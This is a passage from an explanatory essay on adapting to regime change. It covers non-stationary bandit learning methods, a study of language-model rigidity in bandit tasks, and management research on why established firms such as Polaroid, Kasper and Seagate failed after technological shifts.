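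LiCalzi and Marchiori score performance as the average payoff per period, with 0 equal to the payoff from random choice. Without shocks, forgetting barely lowered the score. With τ at 0.5, the original learner scored 0.61 over 5,000 periods, and the fuller rule scored 0.60. One reason is that the original learner gave up too early on options that had failed at first. By the end, it had tried 67% of the options fewer than 15 times, compared with 31% for the fuller rule.

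Even rare shocks produced a difference in performance between the learners. With a shock every 200 periods on average, the original learner's long-run score fell to about 0.20, and at the highest shock rate it was close to 0. Both forgetting rules did better at every level of turbulence, and the fuller rule was clearly the best in the long run. Forgetting old disappointments helped, as well as forgetting outdated successes.

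The inverted U disappeared in this test. Over 5,000 periods, the best value of τ only fell as shocks became more frequent. LiCalzi and Marchiori attribute the original shape to including the stable environment as the first point on the curve. The claim that frequent change reduces the value of exploration therefore holds, and applies more widely than Posen and Levinthal thought. This doesn't mean that a firm should stop trying other options, because organizations still switched options more often as turbulence increased. They need less exploration from τ because the fuller rule sends them back to neglected options by itself.

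### Detecting a change

A learner can also keep its whole history until it has evidence of a change, then start again. This should give it the accuracy of a long average in stable periods and a quick recovery after a change. *A Change-Detection based Framework for Piecewise-stationary Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Liu, Lee and Shroff, 2017) does this with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) detector. The detector estimates an option's normal success rate from an initial sample. After each later trial, it adds the shortfall from that rate, minus a small allowance, to a running total that can't go below zero.

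Suppose the normal success rate is 0.9 and the allowance is 0.1. Each success lowers the total by 0.2, and each failure raises it by 0.8. While the option still succeeds 90% of the time, the total drifts downwards and stays near zero. If the rate drops to 0.3, the total rises by 0.5 per trial on average, so it reaches an alarm level of 5 after about ten trials. A lower alarm level would catch the change sooner but cause more false alarms, each of which discards a record that is still valid. A similar total running in the other direction detects improvements.

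The detector needs fresh data on every option, including those the learner has stopped using, so Liu, Lee and Shroff set aside a small share of trials for options picked at random. When the detector signals a change in one option, their method erases only that option's record.

In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026) add a change detector and a schedule of forced trials to any ordinary bandit learner, and reset the whole learner when the detector signals a change. Their method did better than all the methods they compared it with in nine kinds of bandit problem, using simulated and real data. Their theoretical guarantee covers only changes that are large enough to detect and far enough apart. They also report that an earlier general-purpose method, MASTER, detects nothing within practical time spans, and that its published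 proof contains an error.

A missed change can make the next one harder to detect. Suppose an option yields 0.6 for 50 trials and 0.8 for the next 50, and the detector misses the rise. When the payoff falls back to 0.6, the detector compares it with an average of 0.7, so a drop of 0.2 looks like a drop of 0.1 and takes roughly four times as many observations to confirm. *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) analyses this problem for a learner that tracks a single changing average. Its method ignores small or brief changes, since missing them does little harm, and restarts the average after large ones. On records of processor use in a group of Amazon servers, the method tracked the true level more closely than sliding-window and discounted averages, particularly after a large jump near the end.

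### What change costs even a good learner

Some loss after a change is unavoidable, because the learner needs time to find out what has happened. Theorists measure this loss as regret, the expected shortfall compared with always choosing the best option at each moment.

Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2019), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-Stationary Rewards*, calculate how regret grows with the amount of change. They measure change by V, which adds up the largest movement in any option's average payoff from each period to the next. The drop from 0.9 to 0.3 in the worked example contributes 0.6. For a fixed number of options, the smallest regret that any learner can guarantee over T periods is of the order of

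V^(1/3) × T^(2/3)

In a stable environment, regret is on the order of √T, or only log T if the options are clearly different. Over a million periods, ignoring constants, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14. When V, the amount of change, is 1, the formula gives a regret of 10,000, and multiplying V by eight doubles it. If V grows in proportion to T, regret does too, and no learner can come close to the best choices even in the long run.

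These guarantees are for the worst case, in which the changes come in the hardest pattern that V allows. With only a few abrupt changes, learners can still achieve regret of about √T. Garivier and Moulines show that no learner can guarantee anything better, even if the options are clearly different.

Besbes and colleagues also describe a learner whose regret is within a constant factor of the smallest possible for a given number of options. It erases everything it has learned at fixed intervals of roughly (T/V)^(2/3) periods, or 10,000 in this example. Old data makes an estimate steadier but can also make it wrong, and past a certain age it does more harm than good. Setting the right interval requires knowing V in advance. If V is set much too high, the learner resets too often and wastes effort relearning things that were still true.

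### The same rule fitted to language models

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and a DeepSeek model on two-option bandits. Newer models have since replaced all three. Each model read a list of its past trips to two planets and the gold it found on each trip, then chose where to go next. It made 100 choices per run, with 200 runs for each setting.

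At the least random output setting, the models chose the better planet on at least 95% of trials when it paid off 75% of the time and the other paid off 25%. They switched planets after a failure only 1% to 10% of the time. When both planets paid off 25% of the time, the models still chose one planet on 80 or more of the 100 trials in at least 90% of runs at that setting.

Wang and colleagues fitted the update rule to these choices and found average step sizes between 0.09 and 0.33. They describe these as low, but a learner that averages a long history has a smaller step size, 0.01 after 100 trials. In the worked example, a learner with a step size of 0.09 would switch after 12 bad trials, and one with a step size of 0.33 would switch after three.

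The fitted rule's persistence comes more from how it chooses. It starts with an estimate of 0 for both planets and nearly always picks the one with the higher estimate. After one success on planet X, the estimate for X stays above 0 through any number of failures, so if the rule has never tried Y, it will almost always keep choosing X. The payoffs never changed in this experiment, and Wang and colleagues leave bandit tasks with changing payoffs to future work. The fit therefore doesn't show how quickly the models would recover from a change, especially since they read a list of results and may not calculate anything like q.

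The arithmetic applies more directly to an agent that keeps explicit success rates, like the one in *Memento-Skills*. If a skill worked 900 times in 1,000 and then began to work only 30% of the time, its recorded success rate would take another 2,000 uses to fall to 50%, unless the agent repaired the skill first. With a constant step size of 0.05, the recorded rate would fall below 50% after 22 uses. The agent has the same 1,000 earlier uses in both cases, so the delay comes from giving the oldest uses as much weight as the newest.

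## Why did successful firms fail when their industries changed?

A bandit learner with a long record is slow to switch options after a change, but it eventually does because each time an option fails, the learner lowers its estimate of that option. Some established firms never switched when their industries changed, and others switched but still did badly.

Researchers who have studied these firms since the 1980s attribute the failures to two groups of causes. The first group involves learning and belief, where people in the firm misread the change, lack the new skills, or rely on an assumption that used to be true. The second involves interests and money, where people understand the change well enough but would lose customers, profits or influence by acting on it. Accurate information would correct a misreading, but missing skills would still take time to build, and information would not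 by itself remove a conflict of interest.

### Changes that make old skills useless

Tushman and Anderson asked in 1986 whether the outcome depends on the kind of change. A competence-enhancing change lets firms keep using their existing skills and routines. A faster aircraft is competence-enhancing for an airline, which still needs its routes, crews and ticket offices. A competence-destroying change makes existing skills worth little.

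*Technological discontinuities and organizational environments* examined airlines, cement makers and minicomputer manufacturers. It predicted that few new firms would enter an industry after a competence-enhancing change, and that after a competence-destroying change many would enter while established firms left. According to AcaWiki's summary of the study, the data supported its main hypotheses. But the airlines never went through a competence-destroying change, so the evidence for that half of the theory comes only from the other two industries.

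Counts of firms entering and leaving also fit another explanation. A new technology may open a market with room for newcomers, who would enter even if the established firms had mastered the technology.

### Familiar parts in a new arrangement

Xerox struggled even though its skills were still useful. It had invented the core technologies of the plain-paper copier, and the smaller, more reliable machines that competitors introduced in the mid-1970s required little new science. Xerox still took almost eight years to introduce a competitive product, and it lost half its market share in that time.

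*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) explains such failures by distinguishing a product's components from its architecture, the way they fit together. A ceiling fan and a portable fan both have a motor, a blade and a control system. But a company that has always made ceiling fans has to learn how the weight of a portable fan's housing affects the blade's performance, and how the motor's size limits both.

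Engineers think hard about architecture while an industry is young. Once everyone has accepted a standard design, they concentrate on improving the parts, and what they know about the links between parts becomes habit. The motor group and the blade group meet every week to discuss whatever used to matter. The control designers learn that they need to know the motor's torque but can ignore its materials. In the 1970s, one carmaker designed an engine hood in a new, lighter steel using its traditional methods, which had always worked with the old steel, though nobody knew quite why. The new hood shook with the engine's vibrations.

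Henderson and Clark tested the idea on makers of photolithographic aligners, the machines that project circuit patterns onto silicon wafers through a stencil called a mask. They collected the research costs and sales of every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986, and interviewed more than a hundred people. The basic optical technology hardly changed in those years, but the architecture changed four times, and each time a different firm came to lead the industry.

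| Generation of machine | Leading firm's share of sales | Share of a firm successful in the previous generation |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity aligner | Canon, 67% | Kasper, 8% |
| Scanning projection aligner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First-generation stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second-generation stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

The shares are of all sales up to 1986, when the newest machines had only just come on the market.

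Kasper Instruments supplied about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. These machines press a mask against a wafer, which can damage the mask. A proximity aligner avoids the damage by holding the two slightly apart, but it has to keep the gap exactly even. A contact aligner separates them only while the operator lines them up, so the mechanism that sets the gap needs little precision. Kasper slightly modified this mechanism and used it in a machine that could work either way. Customers rarely used the proximity setting because the mechanism was not accurate or stable enough.

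When customers complained, Kasper's staff blamed many of the problems on errors in processing the wafers, which had been the main source of trouble with contact aligners. When Canon released a much better proximity aligner, a team at Kasper examined it and concluded that it was a copy of their own. They had judged it by the criteria they used for contact aligners, so they missed the redesigned gap mechanism. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

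In the bandit models, a learner can always trace a failure to the option that produced it. Kasper's staff saw plenty of failures but blamed them on the wrong cause, so further complaints could not correct their opinion of the mechanism. This is failure to notice, one of the three faults that can follow a regime change.

GCA's staff also dismissed a rival's machine, Nikon's, as a copy at first. But even after they fully recognized the threat, they could not build a competitive machine. GCA had organized its engineers by component, and few of them were responsible for understanding how the components interacted. This second problem is closer to being unable to learn the new method.

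Spending records show that in nearly every case the established firm invested heavily in the next generation of machines. This counts against the economic explanation that these firms had little reason to develop machines that would replace their own. The evidence on what engineers believed is weaker, because Henderson and Clark held their interviews in 1987 and 1988, when everyone knew which designs had won. They sent the histories back to the people involved for correction, which would catch factual errors but not necessarily hindsight. They also acknowledge other causes, such as Kasper's trouble with automatic alignment and large-scale manufacturing, and its several changes of top management.

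### Strengths that get in the way

Leonard-Barton (1992) found the same difficulty inside individual projects, in a study of 20 cases of new product and process development at five firms. She describes a core capability, something a firm does especially well, as a combination of skills, technical systems, managerial systems and values. The values determine which kinds of work and knowledge people in the firm respect. Each of the four can become what she calls a core rigidity when a project needs something different.

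Suppose a firm is known for its engineering. It hires the best engineers, gives them good laboratories, promotes them and listens to them. If a new product depends mainly on understanding customers, the firm can hire market researchers within months, but they will have little say in a company where engineers make the decisions. Retraining staff would address only one of the four parts of the firm's capability. Huang and Fukushima (2016) complain in *Core Rigidities of Knowledge Set in Product Development* that later research has mostly treated rigidities as a general drawback of capabilities and paid little attention to the four-part framework.

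The study's cases show how a strength can obstruct a project, but not how often. Projects far from a firm's usual work are also harder in themselves, and some would fail even if no existing strength obstructed them.

### Investing where the customers are

Clayton Christensen studied hard disk drive makers, using records of the models each company introduced from the 1970s onwards. Established firms were good at developing difficult and expensive new components when these made drives better for their existing customers. They often fell behind when drives became smaller, although the smaller drives used mostly familiar technology.

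At first, a smaller drive was worse by those customers' standards. In 1981, a typical 8-inch drive for a minicomputer held 60 megabytes, at about $50 per megabyte. A new 5.25-inch drive held 10 megabytes, at about $200 per megabyte. No minicomputer maker wanted it, but it was small enough for a desktop computer. Firms that started by selling to desktop makers improved it until it was good enough for minicomputers too.

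Seagate became a leading maker of 5.25-inch drives, then made the same mistake with 3.5-inch drives. Its engineers had working prototypes in 1985, but its main customers built desktop computers and wanted more capacity rather than a smaller drive. The marketing staff therefore forecast low sales, and managers shelved the project. New companies sold 3.5-inch drives for portable computers, and Seagate didn't begin shipping its own until 1988.

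In Christensen's explanation, a firm's customers and investors in effect decide where its money goes. A manager who proposes a better version of the current disk drive can point to large orders and good margins, while one who proposes a small drive has to ask for engineers and money to serve customers who don't exist yet. The firm can therefore reject the small drive even when everyone involved understands the technology.

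The prototypes make it unlikely that Seagate lacked the skill, but managers may have held back a cheaper product to protect sales of the existing one. Seagate also wrongly forecast low sales, partly because its marketing staff had asked customers who had no use for the product. How far the theory applies outside such cases is disputed, and MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* notes that researchers have seldom tested it.

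### Polaroid

Polaroid, the leader in instant photography, saw digital imaging coming and invested heavily in it. In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) studied the company in depth to learn how managers' beliefs affect a firm's ability to adapt.

From the late 1940s to the late 1970s, Polaroid's sales grew by 23% a year and its profits by 17%. In *Polaroid*, a set of MIT lecture slides, Davies identifies two beliefs behind this success. One was that long, large research programmes lead to great products, and that great products create their own market. The SX-70, an instant camera launched in 1972, took eight and a half years and $500 million to develop. The other was that profit came from film, so Polaroid sold cameras in order to keep selling film, as other companies sold razors in order to keep selling blades.

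Good evidence supported both beliefs. Patents also kept competitors away from the film. Kodak entered the instant photography market in 1976, but Polaroid forced it out in the mid-1980s and received $925 million in damages in 1991.

Polaroid set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986. Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid 8801* describes the prototype that the company showed its stockholders in 1988, an electronic camera that recorded pictures on magnetic tape. Digital imaging accounted for more than 40% of research and development spending by 1989 and 66% by 1996. According to Davies, the work led to major technological breakthroughs.

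Few successful products followed. Polaroid's digital camera, the PDC-2000, came out only in 1996 and cost roughly $3,000 to $5,000. In 1993, a company spokesman had told The Christian Science Monitor (*Polaroid Waits for Research Payoff*) that photography made up 95% of the business and would fall to little more than half in the next decade. In 1997, more than 90% of revenue still came from established products, and digital imaging had lost between $120 million and $130 million. Polaroid filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

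The belief about film set the direction of Polaroid's digital work. The National's *How Polaroid’s deep faith in research helped lead to its downfall* (2021) reproduces a company flow chart from 1985 in which everything leads to a single box labeled "Instant Hard Copy". Polaroid's managers expected people to want prints of electronic pictures, just as they wanted prints from instant cameras, and each print would use up material that Polaroid could sell.

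A calculation with invented figures shows why keeping the digital camera off the market was attractive. Suppose a film customer brings in $250 of profit over several years, mostly from film, while a digital camera brings in $100 once. The company then makes $150 less from each film customer who switches to its digital camera. But some customers will leave film anyway and buy from a competitor. If each does so with probability r, the company makes an average of 250 × (1 − r) dollars per customer by withholding the camera and $100 by selling it, so selling is better once r is above 60%. A competitor with no film business gains $100 from every camera it sells, whatever r is.

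Film profits therefore gave Polaroid a reason to wait as long as its managers thought most customers would stay with film. If they expected 20% of customers to leave film when 80% really would, they would have held back a product that could have made twice as much as waiting.

Polaroid's main fault was preferring the old method, which in this case was a way of making money rather than a type of camera. It had noticed the change, since it had a digital imaging group 20 years before its bankruptcy, and it was able to learn the technology, although it was much slower at turning research into products that people bought. *Inertia and Incentives* (Henderson and Kaplan, 2005) similarly summarizes Tripsas and Gavetti's finding that the top managers had difficulty giving up their belief in a particular business model even when it proved ineffective in the digital world.

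The main rival explanation is that Polaroid was protecting its film profits. Its decision to put two-thirds of its research money into digital imaging doesn't rule this out, because research takes no sales away from film until it leads to a product, and Polaroid was slow to turn its research into products. The record fits a sincere belief in prints, a wish to protect film, or both. Kamal Munir of Cambridge Judge Business School reads the case differently, arguing that "some technical decisions are too important to leave to engineers" because small design choices can affect a company's whole production system, its suppliers and its finances.

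A case study also can't show that a different belief would have saved Polaroid. If Polaroid had given up on prints in 1990, it would have had to compete with large electronics firms at making cheap cameras, which it had never done.

### Sorting the causes

Sunk assets can also cause a firm to fail, even if it has no mistaken beliefs. Suppose an old factory makes a product for $8 a unit in running costs, and a new kind of factory would do it for $6. Building either kind costs $4 per unit made. A newcomer would pay $12 a unit in total with the old kind and $10 with the new, so it builds the new kind. The owner of an old factory has already spent the $4, so the owner would pay $8 a unit to keep running it and $10 to replace it, and therefore keeps it. This is the right decision until the factory wears out or the price falls below $8, but by then the newcomer may have years of practice with the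 new kind.

| Cause | Group | Example | Would accurate information be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of information | Learning and belief | Kasper blaming processing errors | Yes, if it reached the engineers |
| Skill in the old method | Learning and belief | GCA's engineers organized by component | No, they would still need practice |
| Beliefs carried over from success | Learning and belief | Polaroid's faith in film and prints | Yes, if managers accepted it |
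| Demands of current customers | Interests and money | Seagate's shelved drive | Only if the new market was worth more |
| Fear of undercutting existing sales | Interests and money | Film profits at Polaroid | Only if customers were leaving anyway |
| Sunk assets | Interests and money | The old factory | No |
| Internal politics | Interests and money | Pay at Andersen Consulting | No |

The last example comes from Henderson and Kaplan, who argue that the two groups are separate in theory but closely connected in any real firm. Over the years, people learn both what work to do and what work their firm rewards.

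They adapt a model from economics. Let a be a list of how much an employee does of each possible activity, and f a list of what each activity is worth to the firm. Leaving luck aside, the firm gains

y = f · a

which means that each amount is multiplied by its value and the results are added up. The firm usually can't observe a directly, so it pays according to signs of good work, such as sales figures or a supervisor's opinion:

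w = w₀ + b · p

Here w₀ is the fixed salary, p is the list of signs and b is the reward attached to each.

Suppose a manager works 40 hours a week, and an hour spent on film is worth 3 to the firm while an hour spent on digital products is worth 1. The firm sensibly bases the manager's bonus on film sales. When the industry changes, the two values swap. A manager who follows the bonus still spends all 40 hours on film, and the firm gains 40 a week instead of the 120 it would gain from digital products.

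Henderson and Kaplan give three reasons why it is hard in practice to redirect employees with a new bonus, although everyone would adjust in the standard economic model. First, employees may not know what is in their own interest in the new business. Second, their employers don't know which activities will succeed there or what signs to look for, because they spent many years learning what worked in the old business. Third, much of any reward depends on an unwritten promise, such as promotion for good work. Employees trust such a promise because the firm has kept it before, but the firm has no history of rewarding the new kind of work.

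Andersen Consulting, an information technology consultancy, ran into these problems in the late 1980s when it hired experienced strategy consultants from outside. The newcomers expected large individual bonuses. Andersen's existing consultants received none and had come to trust a system in which, as one partner put it, "everyone seems to get what they are due". Nobody knew yet what success in the new business would require. Andersen tried several pay schemes that stayed close to the old one, and many of the newcomers left.

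Kodak is an example of how belief and interest can support each other. Henderson and Kaplan describe managers who acknowledged early that the company's skills had to move from chemistry to electronics. Most accounts of Kodak's decline instead blame inertia and portray a company that underestimated the likelihood of technological change, as Vinokurova (2023) observes in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*. In Henderson and Kaplan's account, the managers hired electronics specialists at every level and sold chemical businesses that might distract them. But film was so profitable that people at Kodak could not imagine another legal business earning as much, and many senior managers wanted to run digital imaging by the company's traditional economic formulas. Kodak spent three years on products that combined film with digital technology, including a compact disc for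 storing photographs, and most observers considered the effort a failure. The company then created a separate digital division, which took many years to make a profit.

A start-up also has to guess which work will be valuable in a new business, but it can set up its pay and organization to fit that guess. An established firm that changes its rewards risks breaking its promises to the people who still run the profitable part of the company.

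## How often does experience harm established firms?

Polaroid and Kasper became case studies because they failed. Established firms that coped with a new technology attract much less attention, so famous failures can't show how often experience leads a firm to fail.

To tell whether managers' attachment to an old method makes firms fail, researchers need to study the survivors as well as the failures. Suppose that 100 established firms face a new technology and 20 fail, including 12 whose managers were attached to the method that had made the firm successful. If the managers of 48 of the 80 survivors were just as attached, then 20% of the attached firms failed and so did 20% of the others, so attachment made no difference. If the managers of only 8 survivors were attached, then 60% of the attached firms failed, against 10% of the others.

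It is also hard to compare firms with more and less experience, because firms choose what to get experience in. In the Mack Institute's *Why Firms Should Be Wary of Sticking With What They Know*, Charlotte Ren describes a study of aircraft projects launched around the world between 1944 and 2000. A manufacturer could develop an aircraft alone, develop it with a partner or build one under licence, and it tended to repeat whichever of these it was already good at. A firm might therefore do well in its tenth joint project because it was always good at partnerships, not because it learned from the first nine. Ren sees a competency trap here, since firms narrow their choices and may miss something better. But a firm that sticks to its real strengths may be choosing correctly.

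### Recent and distant experience

In 1996, Barnett and Hansen tested for the competency trap among Illinois banks, including those that survived. They started from an idea in evolutionary theory called the Red Queen. A bank under pressure from rivals looks for ways to improve, and if it finds them, it becomes a stronger rival. The other banks then have to improve, which puts the first bank under pressure again.

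Barnett and Hansen predicted that a bank's recent experience of competition would help it survive, but that experience from the distant past would harm it, because the bank had adapted to conditions that no longer existed. They also predicted harm for banks that had faced many different generations of rivals. Their estimates of failure rates supported these predictions.

This is better evidence than a case study, but it uses the competition a bank had faced as a proxy for what people there had learned. Banks also fail for reasons that are visible in their accounts. In US records going back to 1863, banks in the worst 5% for both insolvency risk and reliance on expensive funding had a more than 25% chance of failing within three years. Their losses often followed a period of rapid lending. Outdated habits may explain some of that lending, but a bank without long experience can also lend recklessly.

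Later research on the Red Queen describes how success can also make a firm fail by encouraging it to change, whereas a competency trap keeps a firm from changing. A firm that has survived years of competition is closely adapted to its present market, so moving into a new one is especially risky. But its managers take its survival as a sign that it can handle change, which makes them especially inclined to move.

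Sørensen and Stuart (2000), in *Aging, obsolescence, and organizational innovation*, studied patents rather than failures. They found that semiconductor and biotechnology firms patented more as they aged, but in older areas of technology. Experience seems to have made these firms more productive at research but left them further behind the newest work. Patent counts don't show whether this hurt them, since an old field can stay profitable for decades.

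### When confidence grows faster than skill

Firms can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Levitt and March call learning superstitious when it feels convincing but the learner misjudges which actions led to which results. The term goes back to a 1948 experiment in which B. F. Skinner fed pigeons at fixed intervals, regardless of their behavior. The birds began to repeat what they had been doing when the food first arrived, such as walking in circles.

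Managers who buy other companies often can't tell whether a purchase succeeded, because once the buyer has absorbed the acquired company, its results no longer appear separately in the accounts. Managers may then treat the number of deals they have done as a measure of their skill. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, calls this a confidence trap, in which experience increases confidence faster than competence. Banc One, for example, had a lot of practice moving acquired banks onto its own computer systems. At a bank it bought in Colorado, it tried to do this while also completing a different changeover the bank had already begun, and a long period of instability followed.

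Zollo tested the idea on mergers between US banks by surveying the 250 largest bank holding companies. Of the 164 that had made acquisitions and were still independent, 51 replied, and 29 had made enough acquisitions to be included. These 29 banks made 167 acquisitions between 1986 and 1995. Managers rated their bank's acquisitions on a scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo then compared the return on the buyer's shares over the three years after each deal with the return on shares of companies of similar size and valuation. On average, the buyers' shares returned 13 percentage points less.

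The managers' ratings were almost unrelated to these returns, with a correlation of 0.06. Banks that rated their earlier deals highly also tended to do worse on the next one. The table, calculated from Zollo's estimates, shows the difference between a bank that considers 86% of its past deals successful and a similar bank that considers 48% successful.

| Type of bank | Difference in three-year return for the more confident bank, in percentage points |
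|---|---|
| Average in all respects | −14 |
| About 21 earlier deals instead of 11 | −32 |
| Eight or nine manuals and planning tools instead of five | +5 |
| Earlier deals more varied than average | 0 |

The number of earlier deals had no clear effect by itself. Experience did harm when managers had a high opinion of their record. Writing down what the bank had learned, for example in integration manuals or checklists, protected against this because it makes people set out their reasoning and share their mistakes. Variety in past deals, which Zollo measured by how much the acquired banks had differed in profitability, also protected against it. A buyer usually replaces the methods of a weak bank but may want to keep those of a strong one, so managers who have bought both kinds are less likely to believe that one method suits every deal.

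A bank that has just done unusually well will probably do less well next time, whatever its managers believe, which could explain part of the negative effect. Zollo therefore puts more weight on the finding that the effect grows with experience. But the 167 deals came from only 29 banks, so a few unusual banks could strongly influence the result. Managers also gave all their ratings in 1996, so the survey recorded what they thought of early deals years later, not how confident they were when they made the next one. Zollo measured performance on a familiar task and did not test what happens after a regime change.

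Experience of failure may be more useful. According to Zollo, earlier research by Hayward found that companies did better with an acquisition if they had made small losses on previous ones. Yu (2017), in *Is This Time Different?*, studied bank chief executives who had worked in the United States during the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Those who had worked in states where more banks failed went on to run banks that were less likely to fail. Cautious banks may have preferred to hire such people, but the result suggests that old experience does not always do harm.

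### Checking the famous cases

In 2015, King and Baatartogtokh re-examined 77 examples of disruption from two books by Christensen, whose theory grew out of the disk drive industry. They asked roughly 80 experts on the industries in question what had happened. The later essay *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* acknowledges that these cases are unrepresentative and more likely to support the theory, since the books used them to illustrate it.

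The experts' answers still gave the theory limited support. Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption* (2015) lists the number of cases that had each of its four elements:

- In 53 cases, established firms were steadily improving their products.
- In 17, the improvements went beyond what customers needed.
- In 47, established firms could have responded to the newcomer.
- In 48, established firms floundered as a result of the disruption.

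Only seven cases, or 9%, had all four. Digitopoly calls this a very literal reading of the theory, and the count is low mainly because the requirement that products exceed customers' needs limits it to 17 at most. That requirement has little to do with whether experience harms a firm. The last element is more relevant. Even among these supposed disruptions, the established firms did not flounder in 38% of cases. The experts could also count a large loss of market share as floundering, so presumably fewer firms closed than floundered.

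When established firms did flounder, the experts often gave reasons unrelated to habits or beliefs. King and Baatartogtokh describe three such reasons in MIT Sloan Management Review. Some firms carried heavy costs from old commitments. US steelmakers, for example, had agreed to generous pensions and health care while trade barriers protected them, and could not afford these once the barriers fell. In at least 40% of the cases, large-scale production became more advantageous, so the market had room for fewer firms, old or new. And in at least 30%, a new opportunity attracted so many newcomers that one of them was likely to find the best business model. If five established firms and 45 equally inventive newcomers each have the same chance of finding it, a newcomer will do so 90% of the time.

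Predictions avoid the selection problem because they are made before anyone knows which firms will fail. In 1995, Christensen and a co-author suggested that new competitors would displace companies that kept making 2.5-inch disk drives and ignored 1.8-inch ones. By 2015, no company made 1.8-inch drives, while 2.5-inch drives were still one of the two main sizes. In 2003, Christensen and Raynor expected ultrasound to disrupt X-rays and other radiation imaging, but those methods improved faster. Two failed predictions are too few to establish an error rate.

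Expert opinion isn't conclusive either, especially about events from a century ago. But when experts on the same case disagreed, King and Baatartogtokh counted the answer that favoured the theory, so their method probably did not exaggerate the theory's problems. Researchers have not settled the matter since. Konno (2026) reviews the research on disruptive innovation, identifies unresolved issues and proposes another definition of the term.

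### Why disk drive makers waited

Disk drive makers are the standard example of established firms that moved too late. Over four changes in drive size, only about half of the established makers ever adopted the next size, and those that did were about two years behind the newcomers. Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tried to measure how much of the delay came from ordinary business motives.

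Igami focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, using industry records from 1981 to 1998. In Igami's model, an established firm decides each year whether to continue as before, leave the industry or pay to start making the new drive. Newcomers decide whether to enter, and each firm considers what its rivals are likely to do. Igami chose the costs that best explained firms' actual decisions, then reran the model with one motive removed at a time.

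The table gives the results from Igami's 2013 draft. The gap is the difference between the share of newcomers and the share of established firms that had adopted the new drive, averaged over several years.

| Version of the model | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All motives included | 10.3 |
| Established firms ignore the loss of their old sales | 5.3 |
| Firms ignore their influence on rivals' decisions | 16.5 |
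| Newcomers and established firms pay the same to adopt | 51.7 |

The gap falls by about half if established firms have no wish to protect their existing sales. The published version attributes at least 57% of the gap to this motive. Rivalry narrows the gap, because a firm that adopts early makes the new market less attractive to others. Without this incentive, established firms would have fallen even further behind.

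In the model, a firm can also look stuck when it is behaving sensibly. In 1988, an established firm that had not yet adopted the new drive had a 37% chance of doing so, but that chance soon fell to 1%. By then, about a dozen companies were already making the drive, and another could not expect to recover its investment. A visitor to a maker of 5.25-inch drives in 1990 might have blamed its managers' habits for its failure to switch, although switching by then would not have helped.

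Igami's cost estimates leave open the possibility that experience made established firms worse at innovating. Adopting the new drive cost an established firm 1.99 in the model's units and a newcomer 4.60, but the newcomer's figure includes the cost of entering the industry. Subtracting the 4.00 that a firm could get back by selling up leaves 0.60 for the innovation itself, so Igami allows that newcomers may have been better at innovating.

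The model leaves out learning. Igami assumes that every firm correctly foresaw how demand and production costs would develop, and sets aside differences in belief because the data could not support an analysis of them. The model therefore cannot represent mistakes like that of Seagate's marketing staff, who wrongly forecast low sales of 3.5-inch drives. If such mistakes were common, wrong beliefs caused some of the delay that Igami attributes to money.

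### Assets that keep their value

An established firm can be slow to learn and still survive. Tripsas (1997), in *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction*, followed the makers of typesetting machines from 1886 to 1990, a period with three radical changes of technology. Established makers invested in the new machines but often produced inferior versions. In some cases they still did well because they owned other things that customers wanted, most importantly a library of typefaces. A newspaper would want its usual typeface on its next machine, and a newcomer with better technology could not supply it.

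In data from several industries over 26 years, an established firm's research ability helped its performance more after a technological break when the new product needed specialized assets to reach the market.

Fujifilm faced the same collapse in film sales as Kodak, but survived by using its knowledge of chemicals and information technology to make coatings, cosmetics and document-processing products. Its experience was still valuable when applied to products other than film. Fujifilm's digital cameras, which are popularly credited with its survival, barely recovered their operating costs, according to King and Baatartogtokh.

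These firms make survival rates harder to interpret. A typesetter maker with outdated engineering habits counts as a survivor if its typefaces keep it in business, while a flexible company with no such protection may close. Survival rates therefore don't show how often experience makes a firm worse at adapting, because survival also depends on assets such as typefaces.

### Separate units for new business

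If a firm hesitates over a new product because it fears losing existing sales, it can give the product to a separate unit. Management researchers call this a form of ambidexterity, the ability to run the current business efficiently while preparing for the future. In the other form, the same people divide their time between these tasks.

In one simulation, Igami split each established firm into a division that made old drives and an independent venture that could make new ones, so that the venture had no old sales to lose. The simulated ventures adopted the new drive much earlier, and during the 1990s about as many ventures as newcomers were making it.

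But the venture moves sooner because it ignores the old division's lost sales, and the owner still bears that loss. In the invented film company example, a separate camera unit would launch the digital camera even if most customers would otherwise have stayed with film. Separation therefore helps when a firm is waiting too long, but it will also speed up the launch when the firm has good reason to wait.

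Evidence from real firms is weaker. A study of 41 businesses found that ambidexterity was associated with high performance, and a study of 34 high-technology organizations found a similar result. Neither study shows whether the ambidexterity or the high performance came first, and prosperous firms can more easily afford to pursue two strategies at once. Small firms may do better with one strategy because they lack the money and management to run two. Researchers recommend a separate unit for each strategy mainly in industries where long stable periods end in a rare, abrupt change. Where competition changes constantly, firms rely more on having the same people do both kinds of work.

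A separate unit also risks losing the advantages of belonging to an established firm. A new typesetting venture would need its parent's typefaces, and a digital camera venture might want its parent's brand and shops. The more the two share, the more often managers must decide whose interests come first, which is the conflict separation was meant to avoid. Kodak's separate digital division took many years to make a profit, although nobody can say how it would have done inside the main company.

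Some firms cooperate with the newcomer instead. When computer animation arrived, Disney worked with Pixar and later bought it. This let Disney keep using its strengths in marketing and theme parks without first becoming good at computer animation.

### How much of the failure is due to learning?

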